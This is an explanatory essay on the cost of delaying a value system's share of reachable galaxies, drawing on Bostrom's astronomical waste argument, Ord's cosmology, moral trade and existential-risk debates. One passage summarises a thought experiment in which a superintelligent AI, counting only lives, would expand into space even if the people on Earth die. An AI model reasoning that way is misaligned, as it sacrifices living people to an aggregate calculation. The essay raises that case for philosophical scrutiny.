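# The cost in cosmic resources of delaying a value system's share of the future

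## The argument over postponed inclusion and what it assumes

Philosophers who study the very long-term future often treat the matter and energy of other galaxies as resources that people or their successors might one day use. Different groups would use these resources for different ends. If some groups make another wait for its share, they may permanently destroy some value, and people disagree about how much.

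Suppose several groups are negotiating over all the galaxies within reach. Most want to fill their share with various kinds of comfortable, happy lives. One group values wild nature above everything else and would seed its galaxies with ecosystems that include parasites, famine and animals that eat each other alive. The others find this abhorrent, but they know that confident moral majorities have been wrong before, and they can't rule out that the wilderness group sees something they are missing. They could give the group its galaxies now, or refuse for the time being and keep thinking.

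A value system is a set of aims or moral views that could guide the use of resources, and its share is the fraction of reachable resources used according to it. Postponed inclusion means giving a value system its share only after a period in which it has none. The groups can make two mistakes: wrongful exclusion, which means denying a share to a value system that deserves one, and wrongful inclusion, which means giving a share to one that should not have it.

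The case for making the wilderness group wait runs like this:

1. If the groups exclude a value system and later find that it deserved a share, they can grant the share then.
2. If they include it and later find that it deserved nothing, they may be unable to take the share back.
3. So they should exclude it for as long as they are in serious doubt.

A critic can object to step 1 on the grounds that some resources become permanently unreachable while people deliberate, so even a short wait could deprive the wilderness group of an astronomical amount of value. The defender answers that this loss is enormous in absolute terms but a tiny fraction of what remains, so a late grant would still give the group nearly all that an early one would.

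The three numbered steps are a reconstruction. Parts of them appear in online discussions of what people would owe to artificial agents with unfamiliar values, where some argue that people can compensate a wronged party later but cannot recover squandered galaxies. The critic's reply borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates the opportunity cost of each year that passes before people settle the accessible universe. The paper is about slow technological progress, not excluded value systems, and it concludes that utilitarians should try to make eventual settlement more likely rather than hurry it. A reference entry on the LessWrong forum, also titled *Astronomical waste*, explains that the total stock of resources is much larger than the amount lost in a year.

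The philosopher Toby Ord gives the fullest published version of the defender's answer in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). He asks whether there is cause to rush towards the far reaches of space and replies "Not really." For most purposes, he argues, the relative size of the loss is what matters. A delay makes up for the loss if it brings an equally small proportional gain in the speed of the ships, the chance of launching safely or the quality of what people do with each galaxy. Moral doubt bears on the last of these, though Ord does not discuss excluding anyone.

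A little algebra shows how much the critic has to prove. Let *p* be the probability that the value system deserves its share, *V* the value of the share if it does, and *L* the loss from granting the share wrongly and for good. Let *k* be the yearly fractional loss, meaning the part of the still-obtainable total that one year of delay removes, and *T* the number of years the groups wait. As long as *kT* is small, waiting costs about *p* × *kT* × *V* in expectation, and immediate inclusion costs (1 − *p*) × *L*. Waiting is the better choice when

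*p* × *kT* × *V* < (1 − *p*) × *L*.

If *L* equals *V* and the groups are 99 percent sure that the wilderness group deserves its galaxies, waiting is still justified as long as it loses no more than about 1 percent of the share. At 90 percent, the limit is about 11 percent. So a critic who relies on lost resources alone needs a high *k*, a very long *T* or great confidence that the excluded party deserves its share. But the inequality also assumes that the groups eventually reach the right verdict and act on it, which facts about galaxies can't guarantee.

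### Why anyone would divide the cosmos

The idea of dividing galaxies among moral views draws on work about compromise. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that agents with different values who compete for power may all expect to do better by making a deal than by fighting for total control. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, developed the theory for ordinary life, defining moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have made the change without the deal, and each thinks the world is better as a result.

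Trade can work between opponents too. Ord imagines two colleagues who are each about to donate $1,000, one to a gun-rights charity and the other to a gun-control charity. The donations would roughly cancel out, so both people send the money to Oxfam instead. Such a trade requires only that there be something both people value more than a pair of opposing donations.

The possible gains are much larger at cosmic scale. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, describes a majority with fairly ordinary ideas of a good society and a minority of total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the minority takes all the other accessible galaxies. Each side gets a future close to the best it could imagine, because the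 majority has little use for distant galaxies and the minority doesn't mind where its resources are. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, describes a similar future, with everyday values nearby and exotic ones far away, and gives something like it a probability of about 5 percent.

If this is how things might go, groups lose something by excluding others. According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, the gains from trade grow with the number of people who share power. A group with no share has little to trade with. Once the wilderness group had galaxies, it might agree to stock half of them with only plants and microbes in return for a few extra galaxies, and the other groups might consider that an excellent bargain.

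Forethought points out that many value systems could get a near-best future, by their own standards, from a small fraction of all resources, and recommends giving them that fraction. This supports both sides of the argument about waiting, because including such a view now takes few resources, and so does compensating it later, provided that someone still has a few galaxies to spare. Views on which more resources are always better are harder to accommodate, and two of them with different goals may gain almost nothing by trading with each other.

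Inclusion may still be unsafe. Ord is clear that a moral trade is certain to improve things only by the standards of the people who make it, and the animals in the wilderness galaxies would have no part in the trade. A party with resources can also make threats. In Forethought's example, Alice cares nothing for animals and Bob cares a great deal, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. On moral views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, using even a small fraction of resources to carry out such threats could eliminate most of the value of the future. *L* could then be far larger than *V* in the inequality above, and the case for waiting would be correspondingly stronger.

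Ironclad contracts might get round this problem by removing much of the need for trust, and Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make them possible. If the other groups could hold the wilderness group to a promise never to make threats, they would have less reason to keep it out. The same kind of contract could protect an excluded group by obliging the others to keep galaxies in reserve for it.

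### Three kinds of delay

"Delay" can mean quite different things in this dispute, and the defender's answer does not fit all of them.

In the simplest case, no group settles anything until all of them have worked out what they should do about the wilderness group, and about much else. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, among others, have argued for such a pause, which they call the "long reflection". Once humanity has reduced the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level, it should work out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible with the universe. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from centuries to perhaps a million years. During such a pause the stock shrinks only through natural processes, and every group loses roughly the same proportion. Ord's answer about rushing fits this case, since he asks when a single civilisation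 should set out.

If the wilderness group waits while the others settle, however, the total value that people get out of the universe may fall little or not at all, but the group could end up with nothing because others have taken the galaxies. How much it loses depends mostly on whether anyone has set galaxies aside for it, and little on the expansion of space, so a low rate of cosmic loss doesn't mean the group will lose little.

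Finally, the wait may never end, because groups that intend to reconsider may lose the power or the wish to do so. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values, institutions and distributions of power might become locked in during the coming century, so that nobody can change them later. *Stratified Utopia* likewise assumes that the first division of the cosmos would tend to persist, either because values stay stable or because early allocations are hard to undo. If that is right, step 1 is doubtful whatever the physics, because an exclusion that everyone regards as provisional could become permanent. The wilderness group would then lose its entire share.

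So a defender of waiting who shows that a universal pause loses few resources has not yet shown anything about the other two cases. People easily apply a conclusion about one case to another because "we can always let them in later" sounds equally plausible in all three.

### What can still be reached

Distant galaxies are moving away from us and from each other because the space between them is expanding. Cosmologists track the expansion with the scale factor, *a*(*t*), which is the size of space at time *t* relative to its size today. When it reaches 2, galaxies that are far apart now will be twice as far apart. Gravity holds planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies together, so they do not expand with space. Our galaxy belongs to a clump of 55 galaxies called the Local Group, and everything outside it is moving away.

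Ordinary distances between galaxies therefore keep changing, which makes them awkward to work with. Comoving distance avoids this by dividing the ordinary distance by the scale factor. It is like the number of squares between two marks on a rubber sheet with a grid printed on it. As the sheet stretches, the marks move apart, but the number of squares between them stays the same.

A light ray moves at speed *c* through the space around it, but in a short time *dt* it covers only *c dt* / *a*(*t*) of comoving distance, so it covers less each year as space expands. In the standard model of cosmology, cosmic distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Suppose, as a simplification, that this doubling starts today. Light that leaves now then crosses about 8.7 billion light years of comoving distance in the first 12 billion years, half of that in the next 12 billion, half again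 in the 12 billion after that, and so on. The total approaches 17.3 billion light years but never exceeds it.

With a more realistic expansion history, Ord gets 16.5 billion light years. The figure is a little lower because space is now expanding somewhat faster than in the simplified version. He calls the sphere of that radius around us the affectable universe. It contains everything that something leaving here today, at up to the speed of light, could ever reach, including about 20 billion galaxies. Ships travelling at a steady tenth of the speed of light could get only a tenth as far, and so reach about a thousandth of the volume.

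We can see much further than that. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, because light from the early universe set out when space was small and so covered comoving distance quickly. By Ord's estimate it contains some 400 billion galaxies (counting regions that we see only as they were before their galaxies formed), and we could ever affect fewer than 5 percent of them. The observable and affectable radii add up to 62.9 billion light years, the greatest comoving distance that light can cover over the whole history of the universe. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) gives nearly the same figures, 46.2 for the observable radius and 62.9 for the total. All of these figures are based on the assumption that dark energy, the unexplained component that drives the acceleration, stays constant over time. If the expansion does not keep accelerating,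 the limits may not hold.

The same geometry gives step 2 some physical support. Anything that travels more than half the affectable radius from here, a little over 8 billion light years, could never return or send a message back. Ord has in mind explorers who want to report their findings, but the limit would apply equally to the wilderness group. If it settled galaxies beyond that distance, the groups at home would never learn what it did with them. If its ships left today at close to the speed of light for galaxies at the edge of the affectable universe, nobody who set out later could catch up with them there. After roughly 150 billion years, when the Local Group loses contact with everything outside it, no one here could take back any share beyond it.

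For a nearby galaxy, though, physics allows tens of billions of years to change a decision, but politics or war might end that chance much sooner. The groups could also choose partial inclusion, giving the wilderness group something close to home first and holding back the galaxies from which no news would ever return.

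## Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost through delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom kept his estimate of what is lost through delay cautious by considering only the Virgo Supercluster, a small part of the reachable universe. This loose collection of galaxy groups includes our own and contains roughly 10¹³ (10 trillion) stars. He asked how many people those stars could support.

His main estimate counts simulated people, whose minds run on computers instead of brains:

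1. A planet-sized computer that draws on one star's energy could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. This figure assumes very advanced nanotechnology.
2. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating a convincing environment for it adds little.
3. One star could therefore run 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ minds at once, and 10¹³ stars could run 10³⁸.
4. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs about 10³⁸ lives.

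A century has about 3 billion seconds, so the loss per second is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

Anyone who doubts that a computer program could be conscious won't count these as lives. Bostrom therefore repeats the calculation for biological humans, assuming that an average star could support 10 billion of them. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10¹³ lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive today.

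Milan Ćirković had estimated a much larger loss, at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, from the rate at which the supercluster's energy becomes unusable. Bostrom thought this figure unsuitable as a lower bound because it assumes that people could use all of that energy, and no known technology comes close to doing so.

The argument also works for any non-utilitarian view that gives each good thing full weight, no matter how many others exist, and doesn't value things less for happening later. The wilderness group could do the same calculation with ecosystems in place of people.

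### Why safety comes before speed

These numbers seem to call for enormous haste, but Bostrom puts safety first because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. An existential catastrophe, which wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, would forfeit nearly everything. He says that reducing the risk of one by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. (He reaches a different verdict for people who care mainly about those already alive.)

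Bostrom doesn't show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the stars could support people at a steady rate for *D* years. A delay of *T* years then loses *T*/*D* of the total, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point gains 1/100 of it. The two balance when *T* = *D*/100. If *T* is 10 million years, *D* is a billion years, and the yearly fractional loss *k* is 1/*D*, or one part in a billion. If the stars remain useful for 10 billion years, *k* falls to one part in 10 billion and the percentage point offsets a delay of 100 million years.

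The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the same lower figure in a 2013 post, also called *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that because the universe is more than 10 billion years old, it would be surprising if natural processes were destroying much more than one part in 10 billion of its potential each year. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, a decade of delay at this rate loses about a billionth of the attainable value, whereas a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe loses a thousandth, a million times as much. Christiano's argument only gives a reasonable expectation before examining the evidence, and finding the actual rate requires astronomy.

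Here are Bostrom's two estimates side by side, assuming a billion usable years:

| | Simulated people | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per year of delay | 10³⁶ | 10²¹ |
| Lives possible in a billion years | 10⁴⁵ | 10³⁰ |
| Fraction lost per year | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The columns differ by a factor of a million billion in every row except the last, where they agree. The number of stars and the number of people per star scale the yearly loss and the total equally, so they cancel when one is divided by the other. Forethought puts the number of accessible star systems at about 10²², a billion times Bostrom's count of stars. Using that figure would multiply the lives lost by a billion and leave the fraction unchanged. A different estimate of *k* would require a different estimate of how fast resources disappear.

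### Lives or fractions

The other groups seem to have a decisive reason to admit the wilderness group at once if they go by the loss of 10²¹ lives a year, but no reason if they go by the loss of one part in a billion. Which figure they should use depends on what they hope to gain by waiting.

Recall that waiting costs about *p* × *kT* × *V* in expectation, and immediate inclusion costs (1 − *p*) × *L*. Suppose that value grows in proportion to resources, so that twice as many galaxies can hold twice as much good or twice as much harm. Then *L* is some multiple *c* of *V*, where *c* compares the harm in a wrongly granted galaxy with the good in a rightly granted one. Since *V* is now on both sides, it cancels, and waiting is better when

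*p* × *kT* < (1 − *p*) × *c*.

The number of lives no longer affects the result. With *k* at one part in a billion and *c* equal to 1, groups that are 90 percent sure the wilderness group deserves its share could justify waiting about 110 million years. Even if they thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that it didn't deserve its share, they could justify waiting a thousand years, provided the wait would settle the question.

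But they may have a much more parochial reason to wait. For example, admitting the wilderness group this year might cause a political crisis on Earth that would affect 10 billion people, and waiting a year would avoid it. This harm no longer grows with the number of galaxies, so *V* doesn't cancel. Even if the group's share were only a millionth of the supercluster, a year's delay would mean 10¹⁵ fewer biological lives by Bostrom's lower estimate. On a straight count of lives, that loss is far greater than the harm from the crisis, even if the crisis would have killed all 10 billion people.

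A LessWrong essay, *the astronomical sacrifice dilemma*, describes a starker version, in which a superintelligent AI must divide its early resources between keeping people on Earth alive and reaching the rest of the universe's energy sooner. If only the number of lives matters, the AI should expand sooner, even if the people on Earth die. One could reasonably conclude that something else matters too. A short delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the cosmos, but that doesn't justify saving the people on Earth if only numbers count, because they are a far smaller fraction of the possible lives. Ten billion lives are 10⁻²⁰ of the 10³⁰ that the supercluster could support in a billion years.

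People do misuse fractions in this way. Beckstead's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), describes an experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues on two programmes to provide clean water for refugees. Each would save 4,500 people from cholera, one in a camp of 250,000 and the other in a camp of 11,000. Participants preferred the programme in the smaller camp. Beckstead calls this the proportional reasoning fallacy. He suspects that it also explains why one more colony seems to matter less to a civilisation that has already flourished for 100 trillion years than to one that has lasted a billion years.

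The defender of waiting can avoid this mistake. The participants compared equal numbers of lives with camps of different sizes, but the inequality above divides both losses by the same total, so the larger loss remains larger.

### Whether the end date moves

Bostrom counts each year of delay as a year of civilisation permanently lost, which isn't always true. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value humanity produces each year against time, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. An "advancement" shifts the whole future curve to the left, so that everything happens sooner, while a delay shifts it to the right and people spend the gap at roughly today's level.

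The effect on the total depends on what happens at the end of humanity's future. Let *v*₀ be the value humanity produces per year now and *v*₁ the value it produces per year at the end.

If an outside event such as the death of the stars ends civilisation on a fixed date, a delay of *T* years replaces *T* years at the final level with *T* years at the present one, a loss of about (*v*₁ − *v*₀) × *T*. But the delay might also postpone the end by *T* years, for example if civilisation will destroy itself with some future invention and the delay postpones that invention. The delay then adds *T* years at the present level without removing any at the final level, a gain of about *v*₀ × *T*.

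Suppose humanity now produces 1 unit of value per year and will produce a million units per year once it has settled other galaxies, for a billion years. The total is 10¹⁵ units. Now delay settlement by a thousand years:

- With a fixed end date, people lose a thousand years at a million units and gain a thousand at 1 unit. The net loss is just under a billion units, or one millionth of the total.
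- With an end date that moves, they keep all 10¹⁵ units and gain another thousand.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord uses this contrast to question a standard argument for speeding up science and economic growth. Faster progress wouldn't change when an asteroid hits, but it might bring a nuclear war or a premature shortage of resources sooner. He doesn't try to say which kind of ending is more likely.

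A critic of waiting needn't be sure that the end date is fixed. Ord calculates that if humanity's final years are 10 times as good as the present ones, advancing progress is good on average as long as the chance of a fixed end date is above 10 percent. In the example above, where the final years are a million times as good, a chance of one in a million would be enough to make delay bad on average. Doubt does reduce the expected loss, though. If the chance is only 10 percent, the loss is about a tenth of what it would be if the end date were certain to be fixed.

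Ord classes Bostrom's case as a temporary advancement. An earlier start brings forward the period in which civilisation grows to its full size, but it doesn't change when the stars burn out. This classification fits starlight, which stars emit whether or not anyone collects it, better than it fits matter that would stay unchanged until someone arrived. Ord notes that a new location might be better thought of as a fixed stock of resources than as a continuing stream of value, and delay doesn't reduce a stock that never decays.

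In Ord's formula, with a fixed end date, the absolute loss from a year's delay depends on the present and final levels of value and not on how long the future lasts, but the loss as a fraction of the future's total value depends heavily on that length. If humanity has only a million years ahead of it, about the lifespan of a typical species, Ord finds that a one-year advancement is roughly as important as a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of surviving near-term risks. At that rate, Bostrom's one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk would be worth a delay of only 10,000 years.

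### Lasting changes that fall short of catastrophe

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, finds it plausible that safety matters more than speed, but denies that reducing existential risk must therefore be the best way to improve the far future. He calls a lasting change in how history unfolds a "trajectory change". Human extinction would be an extreme case, but changes to moral norms or political institutions can also last, because an arrangement becomes hard to replace once people have built their lives around it, and he gives the QWERTY keyboard as an everyday example.

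Preventing extinction would do more good than making the future one millionth better, but it might be much harder, or more people might already be working on it. Beckstead concludes that Bostrom's argument supports the broader aim of making the lasting features of the future as good as possible.

Even very small improvements of this kind are worth a long delay. If *k* is one part in a billion, making the whole future one millionth better is worth waiting a thousand years. If the wilderness group would control 1 percent of all resources, getting the decision about it permanently wrong could change the value of the future by about 1 percent, as much as a universal delay of 10 million years.

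Bostrom replied that many trajectory changes count as existential catastrophes, because his definition includes becoming permanently stuck in a radically worse state. He also suggested that many civilisations that are good enough might approach the best possible path over time. But he conceded that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures range smoothly from bad to good.

Forethought argues that dividing the cosmos would make intermediate futures more likely, because some groups might use their galaxies well and others badly. Forethought also describes a case in which reducing existential risk is a mistake. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from engineered diseases from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future permanently 5 percent less valuable. If surviving without that government is worth 100, forming it lowers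 the expected value from 99 to 95.

Delay can also change the level of risk. Beckstead's thesis includes a rough calculation based on a 1 percent chance of war between major nuclear powers in the coming century, a 1 percent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 percent chance that a major nuclear war causes extinction. If humanity got through this period in 99 years instead of 100, the risk of war might fall by 1 percent of its original level, which would lower the probability of extinction by one in 100 million. Beckstead puts the expected length of humanity's future at 10 billion years or more, so this change is worth about 100 expected years.

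He accepts that someone else's rough calculation might come out at minus 100 years, but he thinks the effects are unlikely to cancel. By these numbers, a year of waiting could matter a hundred times more through its effect on the risk of war than through the lost year itself, and it isn't obvious whether that effect would be good or bad.

### If the danger never passes

Some critics object to the way Bostrom adds up value. He gives future lives full weight, whereas Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, argue that moral concern for wellbeing should decline with time. He also sets aside the possibility that our actions affect infinitely many people, which Eric Schwitzgebel takes up in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. If every action has infinitely many good and bad effects, the totals are undefined, so nobody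 can compare them.

A more damaging objection, which applies even if Bostrom's ethics are correct, is that humanity may not last as long as he assumes. His trade-off between risk and delay assumes that if people survive the present danger, they will probably have something like a billion years ahead of them. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad calculates the expected value of the future if the danger continues. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk *r* of extinction, so the future's expected value is (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. At a risk of 0.1 percent per century, that is nearly a thousand centuries. At 20 percent, which some people who worry about existential risk consider realistic, it is four.

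In that model, lowering this century's risk from 20 to 19 percent is worth 0.01/0.2 of a century, or five years, whereas Bostrom's figure was over 10 million years. The gain is so small because people who survive this century face the same danger in every later century.

Even a very small risk of extinction adds up over a billion years. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an online reply, gives an example when explaining Thorstad's argument. If the chance of extinction is 0.001 percent per thousand years, humanity has less than a 0.005 percent chance of lasting a billion years.

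Persistent danger also increases the share of the future lost to each year of delay. If civilisation can expect to last only another 400 years, and the danger continues during the delay, each year of waiting loses about 1/400 of that expected future. So anyone who thinks the risk will stay at 20 percent can't also say that *k* is one part in a billion, because a *k* that small requires a long future for civilisation as well as durable stars.

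Thorstad tries several ways to restore the importance of reducing risk. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth about four and a half times the value of the present century, which is still far from astronomical. He thinks the most promising way is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the danger will be high for a few centuries and then become very low, but he doubts that the evidence supports it.

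But much of Bostrom's conclusion holds even if we aren't confident in the hypothesis. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that Thorstad's pessimistic model is right and a 1 percent chance that humanity, if it survives this century, will have a billion safe years. Reducing the risk of extinction this century by one percentage point would then add about 100,000 expected years, nearly all from the unlikely safe future.

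## Galaxies that pass out of reach each year

Bostrom's figure of one part in a billion depends on how long the stars stay useful. The expansion of space also puts resources out of reach, and astronomers have measured the expansion well enough to calculate the rate of loss. Ord puts it at about three galaxies a year out of the 20 billion or so in the affectable universe, or about one part in 5 billion.

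A galaxy passes out of reach this year if a ship leaving today at almost the speed of light would eventually get there, but one leaving next year never would. The galaxy still exists, and people on Earth can still see it as it was in the distant past. Cosmologists call the boundary between reachable and unreachable galaxies the event horizon. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in long-exposure images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it. By Ord's figures, light that left at the Big Bang could in time have reached about 50 times as many galaxies as light that leaves now, so nearly all of the loss happened long before anyone could have begun the journey.

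### Deriving the yearly loss

To find how far a light ray can ever get, add up the pieces of comoving distance, *c dt* / *a*(*t*), that it covers from its departure date *t* onwards:

*R*(*t*) = ∫ *c dt*′ / *a*(*t*′), from *t* to infinity.

For a ray that leaves today, *R* is 16.5 billion light years. Waiting a year removes the first year's piece of the sum and leaves the rest alone. The scale factor is 1 today, so that piece is one light year long, and the radius shrinks by one light year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so for small changes it shrinks three times as fast in proportion:

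*k* = 3 / 16.5 billion = 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

That is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to 5 billion.

Each year's loss can be pictured as a shell one light year thick around the affectable universe. The shell has the same volume as about 3,400 cubes a million light years on a side. Such a cube contains 0.0009 galaxies on average, so the shell contains about three. At the same density, the whole sphere contains 17.5 billion galaxies. Ord rounds this up to 20 billion because the count is uncertain, which brings the yearly loss closer to four. He estimates that the sphere has between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so even at the low end several thousand stars pass out of reach every second.

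The table compares the simple estimate, *kT*, with the loss calculated by tracking the expansion in detail with Ord's equation for the scale factor. The last column assumes 20 billion galaxies at the start.

| Delay | Simple estimate | Detailed calculation | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.000000018% | 0.000000018% | 4 |
| 100 years | 0.0000018% | 0.0000018% | 360 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00018% | 0.00018% | 36,000 |
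| 1 million years | 0.018% | 0.018% | 3.6 million |
| 10 million years | 0.18% | 0.18% | 36 million |
| 1 billion years | 18% | 16.6% | 3.3 billion |
| 10 billion years | 182% | 83% | 17 billion |

The simple estimate treats the loss as a fixed number of galaxies per year. It works well for tens of millions of years but is noticeably too high at a billion. It makes no sense at 10 billion because it would leave no galaxies after 5.5 billion years, when the detailed calculation gives a loss of about 63 percent.

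The fraction of the remaining reachable galaxies lost each year, *k*, stays nearly constant. At any date, it equals 3 divided by the ordinary distance in light years to the edge of the affectable universe, measured at that date. This distance is 16.5 billion light years now and will level off at 17.3 billion, so *k* falls only slightly, from 1.8 to 1.7 parts in 10 billion. The fraction lost after *T* years is therefore close to 1 − *e*^(−*kT*), the formula for decay by a steady percentage. Once cosmic distances are doubling every 12 billion years, the reachable comoving radius will halve in that time and the reachable volume every 4 billion years.

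After 40 billion years, about a thousandth of the original galaxies would still be within reach, and one would leave every three centuries or so. In roughly 150 billion years, the Local Group will be cut off from all other galaxies. Ord calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation. Expansion cannot put the Local Group's own galaxies out of reach, however long the delay.

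By these numbers, waiting loses less than it did by Bostrom's. A one-percentage-point cut in existential risk, which he thought worth 10 million years of delay, is worth about 55 million if departing galaxies are the only loss. In the inequality for the wilderness group, 1 − *e*^(−*kT*) now takes the place of *kT*. If, as before, a wrongly granted galaxy does as much harm as a rightly granted one does good, and the other groups are 90 percent sure that the wilderness group deserves its share, they could justify a universal pause of up to about 650 million years. At 99 percent, the limit is about 56 million years. Both limits are far longer than a million years, the most that people have suggested for a long reflection.

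### Slower ships

No real ship will travel at the speed of light, and slower ships reach far fewer galaxies. However, each year of delay puts only a slightly larger fraction of those galaxies out of reach than it would for ships at light speed.

If ships travel at a steady fraction *f* of the speed of light, their reach is *f* × 16.5 billion light years, and it shrinks by *f* light years for each year of waiting. The fraction of galaxies lost each year is 3*f* divided by *f* × 16.5 billion, so *f* cancels. At a tenth of the speed of light, the groups could reach about 20 million galaxies and would lose one every three centuries, which is the same fraction as before.

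Ord finds that this holds down to about 2 percent of the speed of light. Slower ships couldn't get much beyond 300 million light years, the scale at which the lumpiness of matter starts to even out, so their losses would depend on which galaxies are nearby. Ships slower than about 0.2 percent of the speed of light might not be able to escape the Milky Way's gravity from our location.

Developing faster ships is therefore a good use of a delay. Raising their steady speed from 50 to 51 percent of the speed of light would increase the reachable volume by about 6 percent, enough to make up for a wait of roughly 330 million years.

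The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes, so the ship must fire its engines from time to time to keep a steady speed. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013) calculates the reach of coasting probes as part of a plan for settling every reachable galaxy from the solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show how easily an alien civilisation could have reached us, and so how puzzling it is that none has, but their numbers apply equally to probes leaving from here.

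In their plan, machines take the planet Mercury apart over 31 years and build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors power electromagnetic guns, which fire probes at the target galaxies. Each probe flies straight to its target, because a zigzag route with stops would take longer. It carries a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself from the rock of an asteroid or planet. After the probe arrives, the copies build a new swarm of collectors and send probes to the galaxy's other stars.

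The hard part is stopping. A launcher at home can accelerate a probe, but the probe has to carry its own means of braking, and the fuel for this sets its speed:

- A fission rocket can stop a probe from 50 percent of the speed of light if the whole probe weighs 35 tonnes at launch.
- A fusion rocket can do it from 80 percent with a 15-tonne probe.
- A rocket that burns antimatter can do it from 99 percent with a probe of only 5 kilograms.

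A dust grain of about a trillionth of a kilogram could also destroy a probe at the highest speed, 99 percent of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg would therefore send 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed and two at the lower speeds. Even the version that needs the most energy, which uses fusion rockets, would take about six hours of the Sun's output.

In the next table, the distances and galaxy counts are theirs, with distances converted to light years. The yearly losses follow from their equations.

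| Launch speed | Furthest reach, in light years | Galaxies within reach | Yearly fractional loss | Time to lose one galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 48 years |
| 80% of light speed | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 7 years |
| 99% of light speed | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 15 months |

The counts include only bright galaxies, at less than half the density that Ord uses, so they aren't directly comparable with his 20 billion.

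Launch speed matters more for ships that coast. Raising it from 50 to 99 percent of the speed of light multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by nearly 36 for coasting ships and by about 8 for ships that hold their speed. But coasting barely changes the fraction of galaxies lost each year, because it reduces a ship's reach and the yearly loss of reach in about the same proportion. A coasting probe launched at half the speed of light can reach 4 billion light years, and each year of waiting reduces this by about a quarter of a light year, compared with half a light year for a ship that holds its speed. The loss is smaller because a later probe starts at full speed when an earlier one would already have slowed a little, which makes up part of the distance lost by waiting.

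The design of the machine also makes little difference. Armstrong and Sandberg took 500 tonnes as an upper limit for a machine that can copy itself, based on a cautious design from 1980. Sending machines of that size could take up to 11,400 years of the Sun's output. A delay that long puts about two millionths of the reachable volume out of reach.

### Which galaxies go first

The calculation of *k* treats galaxies as evenly spread, which is nearly true over billions of light years. The losses would still vary from year to year, because gravity binds galaxies into groups and clusters that cross the boundary together. The Virgo cluster has around 1,000 galaxies. If a cluster like it crossed in a single year, that year's loss would equal a few centuries of losses at the average rate.

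A more important assumption is that people would travel all the way to the limit of what they can reach. The galaxies that pass out of reach are always the furthest ones, where ships would arrive last. At or near the speed of light, travellers could get to half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and to 99 percent within 100 billion. The galaxies lost this year are among the remaining 1 percent and would take even longer to reach. A civilisation that never meant to go more than a billion light years from home could, with fast enough ships, wait nearly 50 billion years before losing any galaxy it wanted.

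Some people may care only about galaxies they can reach by a certain date, perhaps because they expect the best resources to have run down by then. A deadline raises the yearly fraction because a year of waiting is a larger share of a shorter journey. Light that leaves now will cover about 13.6 billion light years in the next 30 billion years, so with a deadline 30 billion years away, *k* is 3 divided by 13.6 billion, or 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. With a deadline only 10 billion years away, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

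How much each group loses from a delay also depends on how far away its share is. Suppose the wilderness group's share is the outermost shell of the affectable universe, from 16 to 16.5 billion light years away, which contains about 9 percent of the galaxies. If everyone pauses for a little over 500 million years, the wilderness group loses its entire share and the other groups lose nothing. In Forethought's division, where the majority keeps the Milky Way and the total utilitarians take everything else, the utilitarians would bear the whole loss from a pause. All groups lose the same proportion only if their shares are spread over the same range of distances. They could arrange this by defining each share as a percentage of whatever is still reachable when settlement begins.

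### If dark energy is weakening

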